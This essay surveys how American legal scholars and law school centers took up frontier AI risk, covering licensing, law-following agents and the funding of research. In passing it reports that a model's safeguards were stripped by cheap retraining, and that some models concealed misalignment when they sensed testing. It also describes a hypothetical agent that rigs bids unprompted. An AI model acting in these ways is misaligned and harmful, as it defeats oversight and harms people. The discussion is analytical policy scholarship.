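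In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met in San Francisco to discuss what law could do about these risks. Eight legal scholars published the resulting agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), the following March. It defines a safety concern as the potential for advanced AI to cause "large-scale harm to human life, limb, and freedom". Its examples include bioterrorism and cyberattacks, but also mass surveillance and totalitarianism, so the definition covers some of what worried Georgetown's privacy scholars. A hiring program that unfairly rejects a few hundred applicants would probably fall outside the definition.

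They argue that lawyers already know the central technical problem. They see alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to, as another version of the principal-agent problem. That problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests or knows more. Shareholders, for example, want a company's managers to raise its long-term value, but a manager with a yearly bonus may prefer to cut research and report higher profits now. The law responds with duties of loyalty, required disclosures and limits on what managers may do alone.

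The comparison is useful for finding where instructions will fail, since people with a bonus contract will pursue the number in it instead of the purpose behind it. It is less useful for finding remedies. Managers behave partly because they fear being fired or sued, and Lemley and Casey had already shown that such threats work poorly on machines. Limits on authority work better, since a developer can withhold access to a bank account.

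Most of the agenda is a list of questions that it doesn't try to answer. One is whether the training, release or use of a frontier model should require disclosure, registration or a license, and how to design those requirements. Another is whether regulators should focus on research, the companies that build products, or particular uses.

Two of the agenda's questions concern emergencies. One is whether a government shutdown of a dangerous model would be a "taking" of private property for public use, for which the Constitution requires the government to pay. If a lab has spent $1 billion training a model, officials may hesitate to order an urgent shutdown because taxpayers might owe the lab that much. Courts have traditionally let governments destroy property without paying in a real emergency, as when a city pulls down a house to stop a fire. But the danger from a model may be harder to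 see than a fire, and the lab could argue that its model had hurt nobody.

Another question on the agenda is whether AI companies could legally agree to pause. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so each might be willing to pause only if the others do. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but it would have to write the exemption so that companies couldn't use it to keep prices high.

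### Regulating models as well as their uses

Most earlier legal work on AI dealt with one application at a time, such as hiring, sentencing or self-driving cars. In 2023, an IBM representative urged Congress to regulate AI the same way and leave the underlying technology alone. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) consider that a grave mistake. They want rules for the technology itself, including its design, training and testing, as well as rules for particular uses.

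Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology experimented with a language model that Meta had trained, at an estimated cost of $5 million, to refuse dangerous requests. The model refused to explain how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the model gave step-by-step advice. A law against using AI to make biological weapons would apply to whoever asked the question. To enforce it, officials would have to find that person among everyone with a copy of the model, whereas they could have found Meta before it released the model.

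This is the best of the four reasons that Arbel, Tokson and Lin give. The second is that a general model creates so many risks that passing a separate law for each would be slow and leave gaps. The third is that a review of the whole system could catch harms that legislators had not thought of. The fourth is that many risks are inherent in the technology, wherever people use it. That is plausible for a highly capable system that its own developers can't predict, but less so for discrimination, which Arbel, Tokson and Lin also give as an example. Whether a model treats loan applicants fairly depends heavily on what the bank asks it to predict, so a regulator who had approved the model would still have to examine the bank.

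The plan combines prior review with lawsuits, which can expose misconduct that an agency has missed. It would put the tightest restrictions, or bans, on the most obvious routes to catastrophe: systems that improve themselves, models that anyone can download and alter, and systems connected to a wide range of physical tools.

Critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts legislators from people AI is already hurting. Arbel, Tokson and Lin call this a false choice. They argue that a law requiring developers to submit their models for review would help with both problems, and that fear of disaster can win votes from people who have little interest in privacy or discrimination. They compare this to climate change, where people who have noticed its present effects are more likely to change their minds about the whole problem. Even with public support, though, an agency with 50 engineers would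 have to decide whether they spend the month testing whether models give dangerous help with pathogens or checking hiring software for bias, and those jobs need different skills.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

Rules for developers leave open how an AI agent should act when its instructions conflict with the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that agents in high-stakes settings should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Developers would design these agents to refuse orders that require breaking those laws.

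Suppose two companies sell road salt to the towns in a county, and one of them tells its AI agent to raise profits. The agent works out that the companies could take turns submitting the low bid, and that the other company's agent would agree. This is bid rigging, a federal crime, but the company didn't tell its agent to avoid crimes. An agent built only to serve its user might go ahead without telling anyone. A law-following agent would reject the plan, explain why, and look for a legal way to raise profits, such as cheaper trucking.

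O'Keefe and his co-authors think that loyalty to the user isn't enough, because a perfectly loyal AI agent would help its user break the law. They call such systems "AI henchmen". A human sales manager who is told to rig bids may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, and may report the boss. O'Keefe and his co-authors are most concerned about government. An official who wants to spy illegally on political opponents has always needed other people to go along, and some of them might refuse. With obedient software, the official would no longer need their cooperation.

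The salt company would still be liable, but only once the towns had overpaid and somebody had noticed. Prosecutors would also have to prove an agreement, and the company could say that no human had made one. *Law-Following AI* would place the duty on the agent itself, and developers would build compliance into the agent before anyone used it, so the protection wouldn't depend on a victim discovering the harm. The agent would have legal duties without necessarily having legal rights. Since nobody can jail software, people would have to enforce those duties. A government could, for example, refuse to use an agent until its developer had shown that it follows the law.

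O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current models can read a statute written in ordinary language and reason about how it applies. Citron had written in 2008 that software could only apply fixed rules, which would have made this plan unworkable.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a broader research program. AI companies now write most of the policies that govern how their models behave, with little public input, whereas laws in a democracy come from institutions that voters can influence. Besides obeying legal rules, models could use judges' methods to interpret vague rules. If a policy forbids "harmful" advice, a model could compare a new request with earlier decisions, as a judge compares a new case with precedents. Developers could also borrow from the law of agency, which sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification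 before acting. An AI agent designed that way might have checked with the bookkeeping firm before deleting seven years of accounts.

Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", because an act can be legal and still do great harm. Compliance also raises the question of whose law applies when an agent runs on servers in one country for a user in another. Many crimes depend on intent, which software may not have, so they suggest, among other things, holding a system to the rules that would apply to a human who did the same thing. Because dictators also make laws, they look to rules made by legitimate institutions in democratic societies, but someone would have to decide which institutions qualify.

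A more immediate obstacle is that developers can't be sure an agent has learned to obey the law. Kolt and colleagues note that models have detected when researchers were testing them and have sometimes concealed their misalignment. An agent that behaves well only during tests could pass every test of legal compliance and still rig the bids once deployed.

Noam Kolt, who led that paper with Nicholas Caputo, looks further ahead in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) to AI agents that generally outperform people at intellectual work. The law would govern such agents, but they would also use contracts and courts for their own purposes and might help write, interpret and enforce the rules. This would weaken the appeal of legal alignment, which rests on people having made the law through institutions they control. An agent's obedience to statutes would be much less reassuring if AI agents had drafted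 them.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

Opponents of prior control also argue that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, so the government has no basis for burdening a useful technology. Tutt replied that AI was advancing so fast that regulators might go from "too soon" to "too late" almost at once. Arbel, Tokson and Lin add that AI's future benefits are just as uncertain as its harms, so uncertainty alone can't favor leaving it unregulated. They draw on Cass Sunstein, who has defended precaution when officials can't assign a probability to a possible catastrophe. Officials may then choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin.

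An invented example shows how much depends on that rule. The numbers stand for the net benefit to society.

| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a license | +100 | −1,000 |
| Require a license | +80 | −50 |

A license makes the outcome 20 worse if the model is safe and 950 better if it is dangerous. If the chance of danger is *p*, the license is worth requiring on average when 950*p* > 20(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 2%. Maximin supports the license at any probability, because the worst outcome with a license is −50 and the worst without one is −1,000. So the two methods disagree only when *p* is below about 2%, and someone who puts the risk at 5% can justify the license by the average alone.

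The example assumes that licensing works. Suppose the reviewers miss most dangerous models and a license reduces the average loss only from 1,000 to 900. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of danger would have to exceed about 17% to justify the license, but the license would still be the maximin choice. Maximin is also less helpful if delay could itself be disastrous, for example by holding up a cure for years. Arbel, Tokson and Lin say they don't want to ban AI research, only to add rules where there are now few. That makes precaution less burdensome, but they still have to show that the rules would reduce the danger.

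### What a license would test

A group based mainly at Stanford doubted that they would. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and colleagues, including Ho and Cuéllar, examined four popular proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and found that all four face the same unanswered questions: who in government will coordinate and enforce the rules, how to keep the rules from spreading to every piece of software, and how to agree on ways to measure whether a system is safe.

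Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing can each fail. A developer might disclose thousands of pages that no official has the expertise to check. A registry shows the government which models exist but doesn't make them safer. Without an agreed test, a licensing office may be unable to give good reasons for turning down a model, and a court could then set the refusal aside as arbitrary. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a motive to be lenient, and without common standards it is hard to show that the auditor was wrong.

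Guha and colleagues also warned that regulators' aims conflict. Expensive licenses can keep out small competitors and leave a few large companies in control. Releasing a model for anyone to download helps independent researchers study it, but also lets criminals remove its safeguards.

Sometimes a rule about AI may be the wrong remedy. Arbel, Tokson and Lin concede that knowing the recipe isn't the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The government could instead require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, which would also stop people who had learned the recipe from a textbook. That seems worth doing whatever happens with AI. But it wouldn't stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, and legislators can only regulate the bottlenecks they know about.

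Supporters of prior control can answer part of this criticism by keeping the rules narrow. Scherer and Tutt were writing about AI or algorithms in general, so they had to consider how to define those terms. A law that covers only frontier models would apply to a handful of large companies. It would burden few small competitors and need fewer inspectors, though those inspectors would have to understand the most advanced systems.

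The lack of agreed tests is a harder objection to answer, but the FDA began without them. The 1938 law didn't specify what evidence a drug company had to provide, and the testing of thalidomide was careless. The agency nevertheless delayed approval for a year because the manufacturer's claims didn't match even basic animal trials, and doctors discovered the birth defects during that year. An agency that can ask questions and refuse approval may be useful before anyone has settled the science. But the law let doctors give unapproved drugs to patients as experiments, and the manufacturer had already distributed tens of thousands of doses that way. A handful of American children were born with severe disabilities as a result. An AI licensing law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap, because a developer can use a powerful model internally long before selling it.

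## Legal scholars who took up frontier risk

In the summer of 2023, legal scholars held two workshops on AI a month apart. The July workshop was about generative AI, which produces text and images. A. Feder Cooper and 34 co-authors summarized it in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023). The co-authors included Balkin of Yale, Lemley of Stanford, Paul Ohm of Georgetown and Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley. The August workshop led to the research agenda on AI safety. None of the eight scholars who published it taught at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Georgetown or Berkeley, and none had co-written the July report.

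Most of the legal scholars who first organized to work on frontier risk were outside the technology centers. Some were students and young researchers at Harvard Law School, and some were professors at other law schools. A few well-known professors at the five schools also took up the subject, usually later.

### Students at Harvard Law School

Two of the most cited American legal scholars had written books about catastrophes years earlier. Richard Posner, a federal judge, complained in 2004 that lawyers knew too little science and mathematics to help prevent catastrophes, and urged law schools to train specialists. Cass Sunstein, now at Harvard, published books on worst cases in 2007 and 2021. But according to John Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024), neither connected this work to research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future.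 Existential risk overlaps with frontier risk but also covers dangers that need not involve AI, such as engineered pandemics. Philosophers at Oxford had been studying it for about two decades. One of them, Toby Ord, guessed in 2020 that AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing such a catastrophe within a century, though he conceded that such figures were highly speculative.

In the fall of 2018, members of Harvard Law School's effective altruism group wanted to apply this research to law, and had the idea of an organization that would work out which legal problems most deserved study. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good. Until then, the movement had usually advised law students to take highly paid jobs and give money away. One of Bliss's interviewees summed up the old attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless".

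Christoph Winter, then a visitor at the law school, and Eric Martínez launched the organization as the Legal Priorities Project. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, they met at Harvard in 2019 and had help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. Freund is apparently the Jonas Schuett named in the project's early publications. The project became a nonprofit in 2020. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, provided its first two rounds of funding. The founders considered setting up a center at a leading law school within two years, but the project stayed independent. It is now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with its main offices in Washington and Cambridge, England.

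LawAI's founders now work in several places. Winter taught law in Mexico City and is now at the University of Cambridge, though he still directs LawAI. O'Keefe led a policy team at OpenAI before becoming LawAI's director of research. Martínez is at the University of Chicago, and Freund is at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization. Former LawAI fellows have taken jobs with the US government, the European Union's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and AI companies.

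### How the project chose AI

The Legal Priorities Project started with four subjects: advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied how its members chose among them. He sat in on 59 of the project's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed 53 people from the project and other organizations.

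The project's members tried to choose their cause by asking how many people a problem would affect and how badly, how much attention it was already getting, and whether legal work could reduce it. Bliss calls this the "priorities methodology". Public interest lawyers usually begin with a client, such as a tenant facing eviction, or a cause they already care about.

At first the group favored work on engineered pandemics. They could kill enormous numbers of people, governments were paying little attention, and lawyers could sue laboratories with unsafe practices. Members thought AI was also highly important and neglected, but saw less that lawyers could do about it. They moved to AI when new opportunities for legal and political work appeared. They had published a research agenda in 2021, by Winter, Martínez, O'Keefe, Schuett and others, that noted how little attention legal scholars had paid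 to existential risk.

They chose their tactics by working backward from a goal. One planning document began with the aim that "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded", which they admitted was "far too vague to guide our decision-making". Reaching that goal would require policymakers to know and value research on existential risk. The project would therefore need relationships with policymakers, and before that with the groups that already advised them.

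Members also asked what would happen if they did nothing. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of requiring safety tests without the project's involvement, and a 45% chance if three of its lawyers spend a month on it. Their work would add 5 percentage points, and it would be worthwhile only if they could not do more good elsewhere. The project discussed this question at length when considering whether to comment on a United Nations declaration on future generations. Some of the people Bliss interviewed judged spending in a similar way, pointing out that $5,000 for an event could instead save a child from a preventable illness.

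Because members were supposed to have no favorite cause or tactic, the project could change course quickly. During Bliss's research, it hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer as a litigation team, then moved them toward advising on legislation. But the method depends on estimates that nobody can check. One person told Bliss that cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to 10% would be a major win, but if no catastrophe happened, nobody could tell whether the lawyers had prevented one.

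Critics of the movement say it diverts attention from people who are suffering now. They grew louder in late 2022 after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor who was later convicted of fraud. Some dismissed existential risk as a billionaire's fantasy. Bliss thinks this picture is shallow and inaccurate. Some of the people he interviewed had come from campaigns for social justice or animal welfare, and some gave their own money to fight global poverty.

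Bliss takes other criticisms more seriously. The movement's members are disproportionately white, male and graduates of elite universities, and he suggests that this may make them less sensitive to present injustice. Some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because the proposals seemed to compete with problems their people already had.

It is also unclear whom these lawyers answer to. Future generations can't object to a strategy the way a civil rights lawyer's clients can. Some of the lawyers replied that future people would at least want to survive and have choices. One thought that following the values of people alive today might be "almost irresponsible", because people tend to ignore unlikely disasters and distant generations. This principle is dangerous for anyone trying to influence legislation, since it makes it easy to treat disagreement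 as bias.

Bliss was well placed to learn how these lawyers think, but less so to judge them. He came to share their main concern, joined the project's strategy discussions after his fieldwork, and invited the people he had studied to comment on a draft. He writes that they took a leading role in many government efforts on AI, but he kept most of the details confidential, so readers can't check how much influence they had.

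### Professors at other law schools

The 2024 agenda came mostly from professors who already had established subjects. Matthew Tokson of Utah wrote about the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches, and Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham wrote about cybersecurity and internet platforms. Alan Rozenshtein of Minnesota had been a Justice Department adviser on national security. Peter Salib of Houston worked on constitutional law and economics, and Yonathan Arbel of Alabama on contracts and defamation. They could show other law professors how frontier risk fit into fields those professors already taught.

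Ryan Copus, now at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, had worked on the centers' usual subject. In April 2019, while in a junior teaching post at Harvard Law School, he gave a talk at the Berkman Klein Center on whether the justice system could use predictive algorithms responsibly. Noam Kolt, now at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had already written about large-scale risks from AI before the workshop, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023).

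The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hosted the workshop. Three months earlier it had published a one-sentence statement, signed by the three most-cited AI researchers among others, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Arbel and colleagues published their agenda, they announced the Center for Law & AI Risk, a new organization where scholars could discuss drafts and exchange ideas. Legal scholars could contact Salib for technical help from the Center for AI Safety, including computing power.

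Arbel and colleagues did not say who paid for the workshop, though the host presumably covered some of the cost. It is also unclear who funded the Center for Law & AI Risk. Manifund, a website through which donors support charitable projects, has a record of one grant that fell through. Around the end of 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recommended paying for Arbel, Salib and Kevin Frazier to hold a symposium with a top law review. The money would have covered flights and hotels. If no leading law review was interested, the professors could have spent it on another way to make AI safety more prominent in law, such as a prize competition. Manifund had run out of money for such grants and did not pay.

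The proposal's stated purpose was to give AI safety "credibility and prestige" among legal academics. Donors have built up legal fields before, as the Olin Foundation did by spending heavily on law and economics programs. Because of such support, the number of articles on frontier risk partly reflects how much donors wanted them written, though that doesn't make the scholarship wrong.

Frazier, then at St. Thomas University in Florida and later at the University of Texas, also tried to bring the subject into classrooms. Open Casebook's *A template syllabus* sets out his 16-week course on AI risk, which other professors could copy and change. Students choose a risk, write a memo to an official who could act on it, and pitch their proposal to the class in ten minutes. Frazier thanked the Legal Priorities Project for "encouraging and informing" the work, so the Harvard group had some influence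 on professors elsewhere.

Gabriel Weil of Touro University had worked on climate policy before he published *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. Climate change and AI pose a similar legal problem, in which companies profit from an activity while other people bear much of the risk.

The students' organization and the professors were clearly in contact by the fall of 2024. LawAI's list of publications for that September included an article by its staff on how the law should define a frontier model and a commentary on AI risk by Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein.

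### Professors at Stanford, Yale and Harvard

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar may have been the first of the five schools' well-known professors to take an interest in frontier risk. In 2020, while still a judge, he was a visiting professor at Stanford. The biography that Engstrom and colleagues printed that year lists him as chair of the board of AI Now, a research institute known for its work on the harm AI already does, and as a faculty affiliate of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. These affiliations show that one person could work with both the people studying present harm and those studying safety, but they don't prove that he was worried about catastrophe, since much of the Stanford center's research was about making systems such as self-driving cars reliable. Stronger evidence comes from later years, when he helped lead the California working group that reported on frontier models in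 June 2025.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale came to frontier risk partly through his own specialty and partly through LawAI, the organization that began at Harvard. He had worked on tort law and moral philosophy, and his work on the American Law Institute's liability project and his 2026 article on tort law came from that background. He wrote *Law-Following AI* with co-authors including O'Keefe and Winter, and LawAI presents the idea as the work of its own research team.

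Lawrence Lessig, who had returned to Harvard from Stanford, took up frontier risk as an advocate after decades of work on internet law, copyright and the influence of money in politics. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about dangers. Lessig represented some of the OpenAI employees without charge. The employees' complaint resembled his work on politics, since they said that companies with a financial interest in silence were deciding what the public could know. That August, he joined the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in supporting a California bill on the safety of frontier models.

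Jonathan Zittrain came to frontier risk through his work on the internet. In *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a 2024 essay in The Atlantic, he warned about agents that keep operating after the people who launched them have stopped paying attention. The 2026 framework that compares agents to Pomeranians and wolves continues that argument. Zittrain gives his own opinion in both, so they are stronger evidence of what he thinks than the debates he has organized on frontier risk.

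### The AI Triad and the Berkman Klein Center's program

The main debate is among three groups that the Berkman Klein Center calls the "AI Triad" and that often fail to address one another's arguments. Accelerationists expect AI to improve human life dramatically. Safetyists fear that it could cause a catastrophe. Skeptics doubt both predictions and want to focus on existing problems such as bias. The center's *AI Triad* describes a November 2025 discussion that Zittrain moderated between a speaker from each group: Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Amba Kak of AI Now, whose board Cuéllar had chaired.

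Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a spring 2026 course built around the same groups. The course was open, with the instructors' permission, to students who planned to work on technology in industry, government, nonprofits or legal practice. It began with an intensive technical introduction. Guests then argued for each view, and students examined the assumptions behind those views and worked out what they would do through law, technical standards, new institutions or engineering. A student could finish the course as a safetyist, an accelerationist or a skeptic, but the course shows that the law school now considers frontier risk a position its students should be able to argue for and against.

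The Berkman Klein Center's program has changed, but only modestly. The center's online list of AI work includes 27 events from 2018 and 2019, with talks on biased résumé searches, flawed police data, and software that predicts crime. Judging by the titles and short descriptions, only one was plainly about whether developers of advanced AI would neglect safety. The center's *Having our cake and eating it too* describes that talk, in which Amanda Askell of OpenAI asked whether competition could push companies to spend too little on safety when market pressure, liability and regulation were weak.

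At least six of the 48 events listed for 2025 and 2026, or about one in eight, dealt with frontier risk or AI that might surpass people. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI spoke in April 2025 about governing AI under uncertainty, and Weil spoke in February 2026 about tort law and catastrophe. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought followed that April. Most of the other events covered subjects such as AI companions, surveillance, chatbots and grief.

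People connected with the center also disagree. Arvind Narayanan, a faculty associate, spoke there in April 2025 on his view that AI is a "normal technology". A year later, he and Sayash Kapoor, a center affiliate, wrote about the downsides of extraordinary government intervention against AI risks. Alex Pascal of the center told Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* that policymakers should mostly treat AI like other products, though he was concerned about truly autonomous agents and hoped the Hugging Face break-in had been a wake-up call. Bruce Schneier, another affiliate, concluded from the break-in that attempts to control AI were futile and that policy should turn to defense.

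### Who led the change

Georgetown and Berkeley also have well-known research groups on frontier risk, but the best-known ones are outside their law schools. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is part of its school of foreign service, and computer scientists lead Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Georgetown's law school has a small connection to the subject because its *Journal of Legal Ethics* published Bliss's study. It is less clear whether professors at either law school took up frontier risk themselves.

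| Person | School or employer | Earlier subject | Early work on frontier risk | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph Winter | Harvard (visitor), now Cambridge | Law and psychology | Legal Priorities Project agenda, 2021 | Harvard group |
| Eric Martínez | Harvard, now Chicago | Law and psychology | Same agenda | Harvard group |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Harvard, now LawAI | None (student) | Same agenda | Harvard group |
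| Jonas Freund (Schuett) | Centre for the Governance of AI | None (young researcher) | Same agenda | Harvard group |
| Noam Kolt | Hebrew University | Consumer contracts | *Algorithmic Black Swans*, 2023 | Other schools |
| Yonathan Arbel | Alabama | Contracts, defamation | *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024 | Other schools |
| Matthew Tokson | Utah | Police searches, internet law | Same article | Other schools |
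| Peter Salib | Houston | Constitutional law, economics | Agenda with Arbel and colleagues, 2024 | Other schools |
| Chinmayi Sharma | Fordham | Cybersecurity, platforms | Same agenda | Other schools |
| Alan Rozenshtein | Minnesota | National security | Same agenda | Other schools |
| Kevin Frazier | St. Thomas, then Texas | Internet infrastructure | Same agenda | Other schools |
| Ryan Copus | Missouri–Kansas City | Civil procedure, court algorithms | Same agenda | Other schools |
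| Gabriel Weil | Touro | Climate policy | Article on tort law and catastrophe, 2024 | Other schools |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Stanford | Administrative law | California working group, 2024–25 | Five schools |
| Lawrence Lessig | Harvard | Internet law, political corruption | Represented OpenAI employees, 2024 | Five schools |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard | Internet governance | Essay on AI agents, 2024 | Five schools |
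| Ketan Ramakrishnan | Yale | Torts, moral philosophy | *Law-Following AI*, 2025 | Five schools |

The dates suggest that people outside the centers led. The Legal Priorities Project published its agenda three years before Lessig and Zittrain took up the subject in public. When the Berkman Klein Center began holding regular events on frontier risk, it invited people such as Arnold, McGrail and Weil, who had developed their ideas elsewhere. Harvard Law School matters in this history mainly because the project's founders met there. The centers had earlier chances to lead. Tutt, who proposed an FDA for algorithms, had been a fellow at Yale's center, and Askell spoke at Harvard's in 2019, but neither center built a program around the subject at the time.

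Cuéllar is the strongest counterexample. He came from the established field of administrative law, and his role in the California working group brought him closer to legislation than most of the people in the table. Professors like him and Lessig could also get people to listen when a group of recent graduates could not. But by the time they used that influence to address frontier models, others had already spent several years framing the danger as legal questions.

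## Why the centers favored deployed systems

In the fall of 2018, people at Harvard Law School had very different views of which AI problems lawyers should study. The Berkman Klein Center was spending millions of dollars to study bail scores, disinformation and self-driving cars, while a few effective altruists were planning the organization that became LawAI. Both groups had access to the same case law, courts and AI systems, so a good explanation of the centers' choice also has to account for why the effective altruists chose differently.

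The centers' focus on deployed systems has five plausible explanations. Lawyers may need an injured person before they can work on a problem. Clinics may have steered the centers toward their clients' problems, or donors may have paid only for work on deployed systems. The dangerous systems may not have existed yet. Or the scholars may have believed that talk of future AI did harm. The record best supports the last two explanations, and donors' money probably enlarged a program the scholars already wanted.

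### Injured plaintiffs and clinic clients

Law professors' habit of studying the disputes that American judges decide doesn't explain why the centers favored deployed systems, because the centers' scholars also studied problems over which nobody could yet sue. Surveillance was one of their main subjects, even though people who feared it couldn't always sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government was intercepting their calls abroad, because they couldn't show that the injury was "certainly impending". Few of the people in the databases that *The Perpetual Line-Up* described could have shown a court any injury, and Georgetown's researchers responded by drafting a statute.

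Lawyers in other fields have also worked on accidents that hadn't happened. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build nuclear reactors only with a federal license, and it gave anyone whose interests a license might affect the right to a hearing. Two years later the Atomic Energy Commission approved construction of a reactor about 30 miles from Detroit, although its own safety advisers had doubts. Labor unions challenged the permit and won in the appeals court, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could let construction begin and settle the remaining safety questions before the reactor ran. In 1966, ten years after the unions' lawyers had raised the danger of an accident, some of the reactor's fuel melted, without hurting anyone.

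Lawyers can contest a permit decision once Congress has created the permit. Under drug law, for example, a company that the FDA turns down can demand a hearing and then go to court. In 2017 no American law required a permit to train an AI model, so lawyers had nothing comparable to litigate. But somebody has to propose such a law first, and the centers' scholars often proposed laws. Scherer and Tutt, who had ordinary legal training, proposed such laws for AI. If legal training explained the focus on deployed systems, specialists in tort law, who study injuries, would also have avoided frontier risk, but Weil and Ramakrishnan worked on it.

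A weaker version of the explanation holds up better. Lawyers can work without a plaintiff, but they are used to asking for evidence. Drug and reactor licensing both came after people had seen the danger, since the 1938 drug law followed a mass poisoning and the 1954 reactor law followed Hiroshima. Zittrain came close to this view in *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*, the Berkman Klein Center's 2024–25 update, when he said that "regulation is meant to solve problems right in front of us". He added that regulators sometimes turn to duller matters, such as engineers' visas, before existential risk or even well-documented potential for bias. That is a plausible account of how governments behave, but it can't explain why scholars studied bias and left existential risk alone.

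The centers' focus on deployed systems does not seem to have come from their clinics, even though clinics need clients and most clients already have a problem. At Harvard, the clinic followed the research, since the Cyberlaw Clinic formed its track on algorithms and justice when the Berkman Klein Center launched its AI initiative. Neither Citron's article nor Barocas and Selbst's arose from a clinic case. The ACLU, not a center's clinic, represented the Idaho plaintiffs, and Yale's students did not need an injured client to ask Connecticut for its records.

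Frontier risk can also produce clients for law school clinics. Lessig found some among OpenAI's employees in 2024, and a clinic that already served journalists or researchers could have advised people like them. Harvard Law School's *Research Programs* page lists a March 2026 event called "Impact Litigation for Safe AI", on using the courts to hold AI labs accountable for harms ranging from chatbot suicides to autonomous agents. Few such clients existed in 2017, so the clinics had little reason to push the centers toward frontier risk. Clients therefore help explain why the focus on deployed systems lasted, but they don't explain well how it began.

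### The $26 million initiative

The funding is better documented. In January 2017 the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced what became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Luminate, a foundation started by the Omidyar Group, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $1 million, for a total of $26 million.

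Etulain, Barry and Horváth, of the research firm Caribou Digital, evaluated the initiative for its funders in 2022. The initiative had awarded about $23.3 million to 39 organizations. Its two hosts received 62% of the money through five awards, with about $8.3 million going to Berkman Klein and $6.2 million to the Media Lab.

The projects nearly all concerned systems already in use, as we would expect if donors' money explains the focus. The evaluation counts 42 projects and describes them in 37 entries, partly because it groups the hosts' five awards into two. The amounts in those entries add up to roughly the whole sum, so the entries can't omit much. None of the descriptions mentions catastrophe, loss of control or long-term risk. The ACLU of Massachusetts received $500,000 for work that included a campaign against government face surveillance. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group got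 $300,000 and studied pretrial risk scores. Psychologists at the University of Regina got $275,000 to study why people believe false stories on social media, and the *Seattle Times* got $125,000 to cover AI for a year.

A $250,000 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Freund now works, came closest to being an exception. The centre's researchers collected AI experts' opinions and forecasts and surveyed the public. Two Harvard grants are borderline. A program on international law received $280,685 to study AI in armed conflict, and an ethics center received $120,000 for fellows and for work on overseeing emerging technologies. The three grants total less than 3% of the money. The hosts' own awards also paid for many small activities, some of which could reflect an interest in frontier risk. For example, Askell spoke at Berkman Klein in 2019, while the initiative was running.

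The donors did not necessarily cause this pattern. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative said its subjects were among the most impactful "near-term arenas" where people were deploying AI, but the hosts had written the proposal for using the money. The initiative's director, Tim Hwang, and the hosts also found the recipients of 29 other grants through their own networks. Hoffman, one of the two largest donors, had helped fund OpenAI, whose founders spoke openly of human-level AI, so he evidently didn't object to thinking about advanced systems.

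The initiative's money can't have created the preference for studying deployed systems, which was older and more widespread than the initiative. Citron, Barocas and Selbst, and Georgetown's face recognition researchers had all published before the initiative made its first grant. The evaluation lists no grant to the Yale, Stanford or Georgetown centers. The University of California, Berkeley, received $400,000 for a software package and research on fairness in algorithms. The money surely allowed Berkman Klein to do much more work on deployed systems, but its program stayed mostly on present harms after the initiative ended in 2022.

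Early successes may have reinforced the choice to focus on deployed systems. Ten of the 39 grantees linked their work to specific changes in policy or business practice. One of these changes was a New York City law that requires the police to publish how they use surveillance technology and what effects it may have. Lawyers who work to prevent a catastrophe can seldom show donors anything comparable. The Legal Priorities Project could grow because Ben Delo was willing to fund its work without such results.

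### The technology of 2017
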